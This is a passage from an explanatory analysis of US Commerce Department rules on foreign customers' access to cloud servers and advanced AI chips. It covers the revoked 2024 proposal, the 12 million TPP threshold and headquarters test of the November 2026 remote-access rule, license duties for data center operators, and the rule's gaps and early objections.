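Commerce appears never to have issued a final version of the proposal, so its requirements bind nobody. Within the limits of sanctions and export law, American providers still decide how carefully to check a foreign customer who rents an ordinary server. The government has gone further only for large amounts of AI computing. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to get a license before using advanced chips in data centers abroad to supply such computing to Chinese companies and some others.

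### What remains of the 2024 proposal

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop or change whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers is still in force, as the emergency notice of March 2026 shows.

| Part of the proposal | Order that called for it | Does the mandate survive? |
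|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on direct foreign customers (7.302) | 2021 | Yes |
| Exemptions (7.306) | 2021 | Yes |
| Special measures (7.307) | 2021 | Yes, but only after a final identity rule |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers (7.303) | 2023 | No |
| Reports on AI training (7.308) | 2023 | No |

Without a final identity rule, Commerce can't use special measures. If the hosting company in Montevideo ignored attacks today, the government would have to use sanctions or another power.

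Commerce could still finish the surviving parts on their own, and BSA had already asked for separate rules on identity and AI. But without section 7.303, the problem of foreign resellers that hold no records would remain. Commerce might argue that it needs reseller checks to carry out the 2021 order, since the order's special measures already deal with resellers. That argument would be much weaker for the training reports, because the 2021 order does not cover AI training.

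### How export controls reached rented chips

For years, export controls hardly applied to cloud services. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that Commerce advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. Commerce confirmed this in 2014. A company in Shenzhen that couldn't legally buy an advanced AI chip could therefore rent one in another country.

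In November 2023, Commerce began to consider where a chip's buyer had its headquarters, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, Commerce's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Iran and North Korea. The Shenzhen company could no longer avoid the controls by having a subsidiary in Osaka buy the chips, but it could still rent them from someone else's data center there.

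The Biden administration tried to address rented access to chips in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the rule sorted countries into three tiers, with no license needed for exports to the first, licenses usually granted for the second, and licenses usually refused for the third, which included China. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra adds that some recipients had to certify that they would not pass chips on, including by renting out access to them as IaaS. The government would therefore have judged countries and relied on data center operators to vouch for their own customers.

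Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it never did. In a policy statement the same month, it warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if the company knew that the provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A chip exporter might find out who the provider's customers were, but it would seldom know how their models would be used.

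The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test into a section of the regulations that Commerce was no longer fully enforcing, so it was unclear whether the test still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the test still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. Genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the export rules did not have to stop using their chips.

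Meanwhile, Commerce had set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China itself, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The text filed with the Federal Register requires the final recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. A Chinese buyer would therefore judge its own remote customers for the US government, which would have few ways to check the results.

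### How much computing needs a license?

The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips abroad if the sender has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply a significant volume of computing to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The requirement applies whether or not those companies have ever done anything suspicious.

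"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000 at 16 bits (1,000 times 16) and the same at 8 bits, so TPP avoids the question of precision, which the 2023 order's test left open.

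The threshold is about 750 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount in the 2023 test. The November rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the training reports probably would have, though only if their headquarters are in a country the rule targets. The company in Seoul could rent 100,000 chips, 133 times the threshold, without needing a license under this test, but if a Shenzhen company bought it, renting 1,000 would require one.

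TPP measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a three-hour test would exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for two years would not, even though it could perform about 4,000 times as many operations. The threshold is a crude way to find dangerous projects, but a data center can apply it before the customer starts work, without predicting how efficient the software will be.

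It is unclear how operators should count chips toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster explained that the threshold covers a single data center or several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose ten Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s from a data center in Osaka. Together they exceed the threshold, but none does alone. In the rule's introduction, Commerce refers in one place to computing supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity", so the threshold could apply to all the customers together or to each one separately. A cautious operator would add them together. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

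A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. No operator would see more than the threshold, and only someone with information from several of them could recognize the pattern. Training one model this way would be slower than in a single data center, but the customer could easily use the chips for ten smaller jobs.

The rule applies to running finished models as well as training them. An operator in Osaka can therefore mostly count chips and doesn't have to decide whether what a customer says about a chatbot is true.

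One important exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. An operator relying on it would have to know what the customer's software does, and cloud companies told Commerce in 2024 that they couldn't see that. Power readings might not help much, because recommender systems need training too. The operator would probably have to depend on the customer's word and a contract that forbids other uses.

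### Headquarters, parents and owners

The headquarters test is not quite a test of who owns the customer. Suppose four companies each want to rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka:

- a design firm in Paris whose parent company is in Shenzhen
- another Paris firm, run and wholly owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there
- a third Paris firm in which a Beijing fund holds 30 percent and French investors hold the rest
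- a Shanghai carmaker with its own head office there and an American parent

The design firm counts because of its parent. The Chinese citizen's firm doesn't, since its headquarters are in Paris and it has no Chinese parent. The Beijing fund's stake probably isn't enough to make it a parent, although an operator would want to know whether the fund controlled the firm in other ways. The carmaker appears to count despite its American parent, because either a company's own headquarters or its parent's can meet the test.

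Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have checked the identity of these firms' foreign beneficial owners, but a firm would not have been more suspect just for having them. Under the November rule, an individual's stake matters mainly as evidence of where the company's real parent or headquarters might be.

Commerce requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. That includes looking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people and companies in D:5 countries or Macau. Checking ownership makes sense because a company's headquarters may exist only on paper. If a company in Singapore has one director, no staff and an owner who runs it from Shanghai, its registered address is weak evidence of where it is really headquartered.

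The word "robust" is about as unclear as "risk-based" was in the proposal. An operator might search company registers, ask for an ownership chart and have a lawyer confirm it, and still not know whether Commerce would consider that enough. As under the proposal, the risk of a violation gives the operator a strong reason to turn away doubtful customers, such as the third Paris firm.

### Who investigates, and who applies?

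The duty to apply for a license depends on what each company knows and when it learns it. If an American exporter sells 2,000 H100s to the Osaka operator and has no reason to expect Chinese customers, the exporter needs no license under the remote-access control. Suppose the Paris design firm asks the operator for access to 1,000 of the chips three months later, and the operator discovers that the firm has a parent in Shenzhen. The operator must then get a license before providing access, because the chips would be put to a new use.

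If the exporter had known about the design firm's contract before shipping, it would have needed the license. It couldn't avoid this by refusing to look at the operator's customer list, because "knowledge" in export law includes willful avoidance of facts, and the proposal took its standard from there. The exporter would still know much less than the operator about the operator's future customers.

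Morrison Foerster noted that the control applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. It also applies to covered American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value, whereas many other export controls exempt foreign products that contain only a little American technology.

The November rule also covers "direct or indirect access", so a customer can't easily avoid it by going through a reseller. If the Osaka operator rents chips to a Singapore reseller that it knows serves the Shenzhen company, the operator needs a license. The rule reaches further down a chain of resellers than the proposal's definition of a foreign reseller clearly did. But the proposal would have required foreign resellers to have written identity programs, while the November rule depends more on what the operator can find out.

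Operators that were already supplying significant computing to affected customers before 19 November 2026 must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that misses the deadline could therefore lose access to new chips, rather than simply being ordered to disconnect the customer. Operators also bear the risk of a slow decision, because applying by the deadline isn't enough. Commerce will review applications case by case.

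A license also means the government learns about a customer earlier. The proposal's training reports would have come after the transaction, but under the November rule, Commerce considers the customer before access begins. An American company running the Osaka data center might still have to comply with the Stored Communications Act when it named the customer in its application, but a customer that wanted the chips would have good reason to consent.

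The rule's reporting duty applies to exporters that ship advanced chips under a license exemption. Exporters now need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but the exemption doesn't let it supply significant computing to the Shenzhen company without a license.

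### Data centers in the United States

The Shenzhen company may be able to avoid all this by renting in Oregon. The new control applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a foreign country. Shipping a chip from a warehouse in California to a data center in Oregon is none of these.

In the rule's introduction, Commerce refers to data centers "wherever located", which seems to include American ones. But the summary refers to "overseas data centers", and Commerce describes the purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centers. The narrower reading, which covers only foreign data centers, fits the legal definitions better.

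The proposal's identity checks and training reports, which would have applied to the provider in Oregon, are not in force, and the November rule appears to require neither a license nor a report. Sanctions and export rules against Americans knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence would still apply, but a company that wants 1,000 chips for an ordinary language model might trigger neither.

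Domestic rentals may worry the government less because investigators can serve a warrant on a US provider much more easily than on a foreign one, though a warrant helps only once investigators suspect the customer.

### The old and new division of decisions

The November rule covers a different group of customers from the proposal, so it replaces only some of the proposed judgments.

| Decision | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
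|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The provider verifies foreign customers; foreign resellers verify their own | The exporter or data center finds out where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters |
| Is the customer's conduct suspicious? | The provider or foreign reseller, if it runs an abuse deterrence program | No general test of conduct |
| Is the computing dangerous enough to matter? | Commerce defines the models; the provider judges whether training could produce one | Commerce sets 12 million TPP; the data center counts the chips and identifies recommender systems |
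| Must the customer be excluded? | Commerce, by special measure; the provider, if it can't establish identity | Commerce grants or refuses a license; companies can still refuse to deal |
| Are the company's own checks good enough? | The provider certifies them; Commerce can assess them | The company decides what "robust" due diligence requires; Commerce can disagree when it enforces the rule |
| When does Commerce learn of a large AI customer? | After the transaction, through a report | Before the access begins, through a license application |

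For AI computing abroad, the government now broadly sets the categories of customer, and companies establish the facts about each one. Commerce chose the countries and the threshold, and the Osaka operator has to find out that the Paris design firm belongs to a Shenzhen company. Commerce can still judge individual customers, because it can grant a license to one Chinese company and refuse another.

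The description doesn't fit ordinary cloud services. A Chinese or Brazilian customer who wants one small server for an attack is far below the threshold. The American provider can ask for a passport, accept an email address or refuse service. An AI rule based on chips was never likely to solve the original problem of attackers who rent and abandon cheap servers.

### Early objections and a bill in Congress

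Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, who had never seen the bureau issue a rule written by someone else. This doesn't show that the rule is wrong, but Commerce staff's experience would have been useful in the drafting, because the department will have to run the license system and answer questions about headquarters and linked data centers.

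The rule took effect before the public could comment on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior public comment. Commerce could therefore set a binding threshold without asking cloud companies first, which they had objected to in the proposal. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but most of the 90 days for existing services will have passed by then.

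Morrison Foerster also called the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data center deployments "significant but contestable". Operators that rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026 could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to argue that cloud access was outside the export rules. Their case would be weaker if the chips had gone abroad specifically for a Chinese company, because the headquarters test for shipments dates from 2023.

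The rule has support in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closed loopholes China had used for years.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving Commerce clear power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. The November rule had to work less directly, by controlling what people do with exported chips. The bill covers a foreign person's access over a network whether or not a chip has crossed a border, so Commerce could probably also use it to control access to the data center in Oregon.
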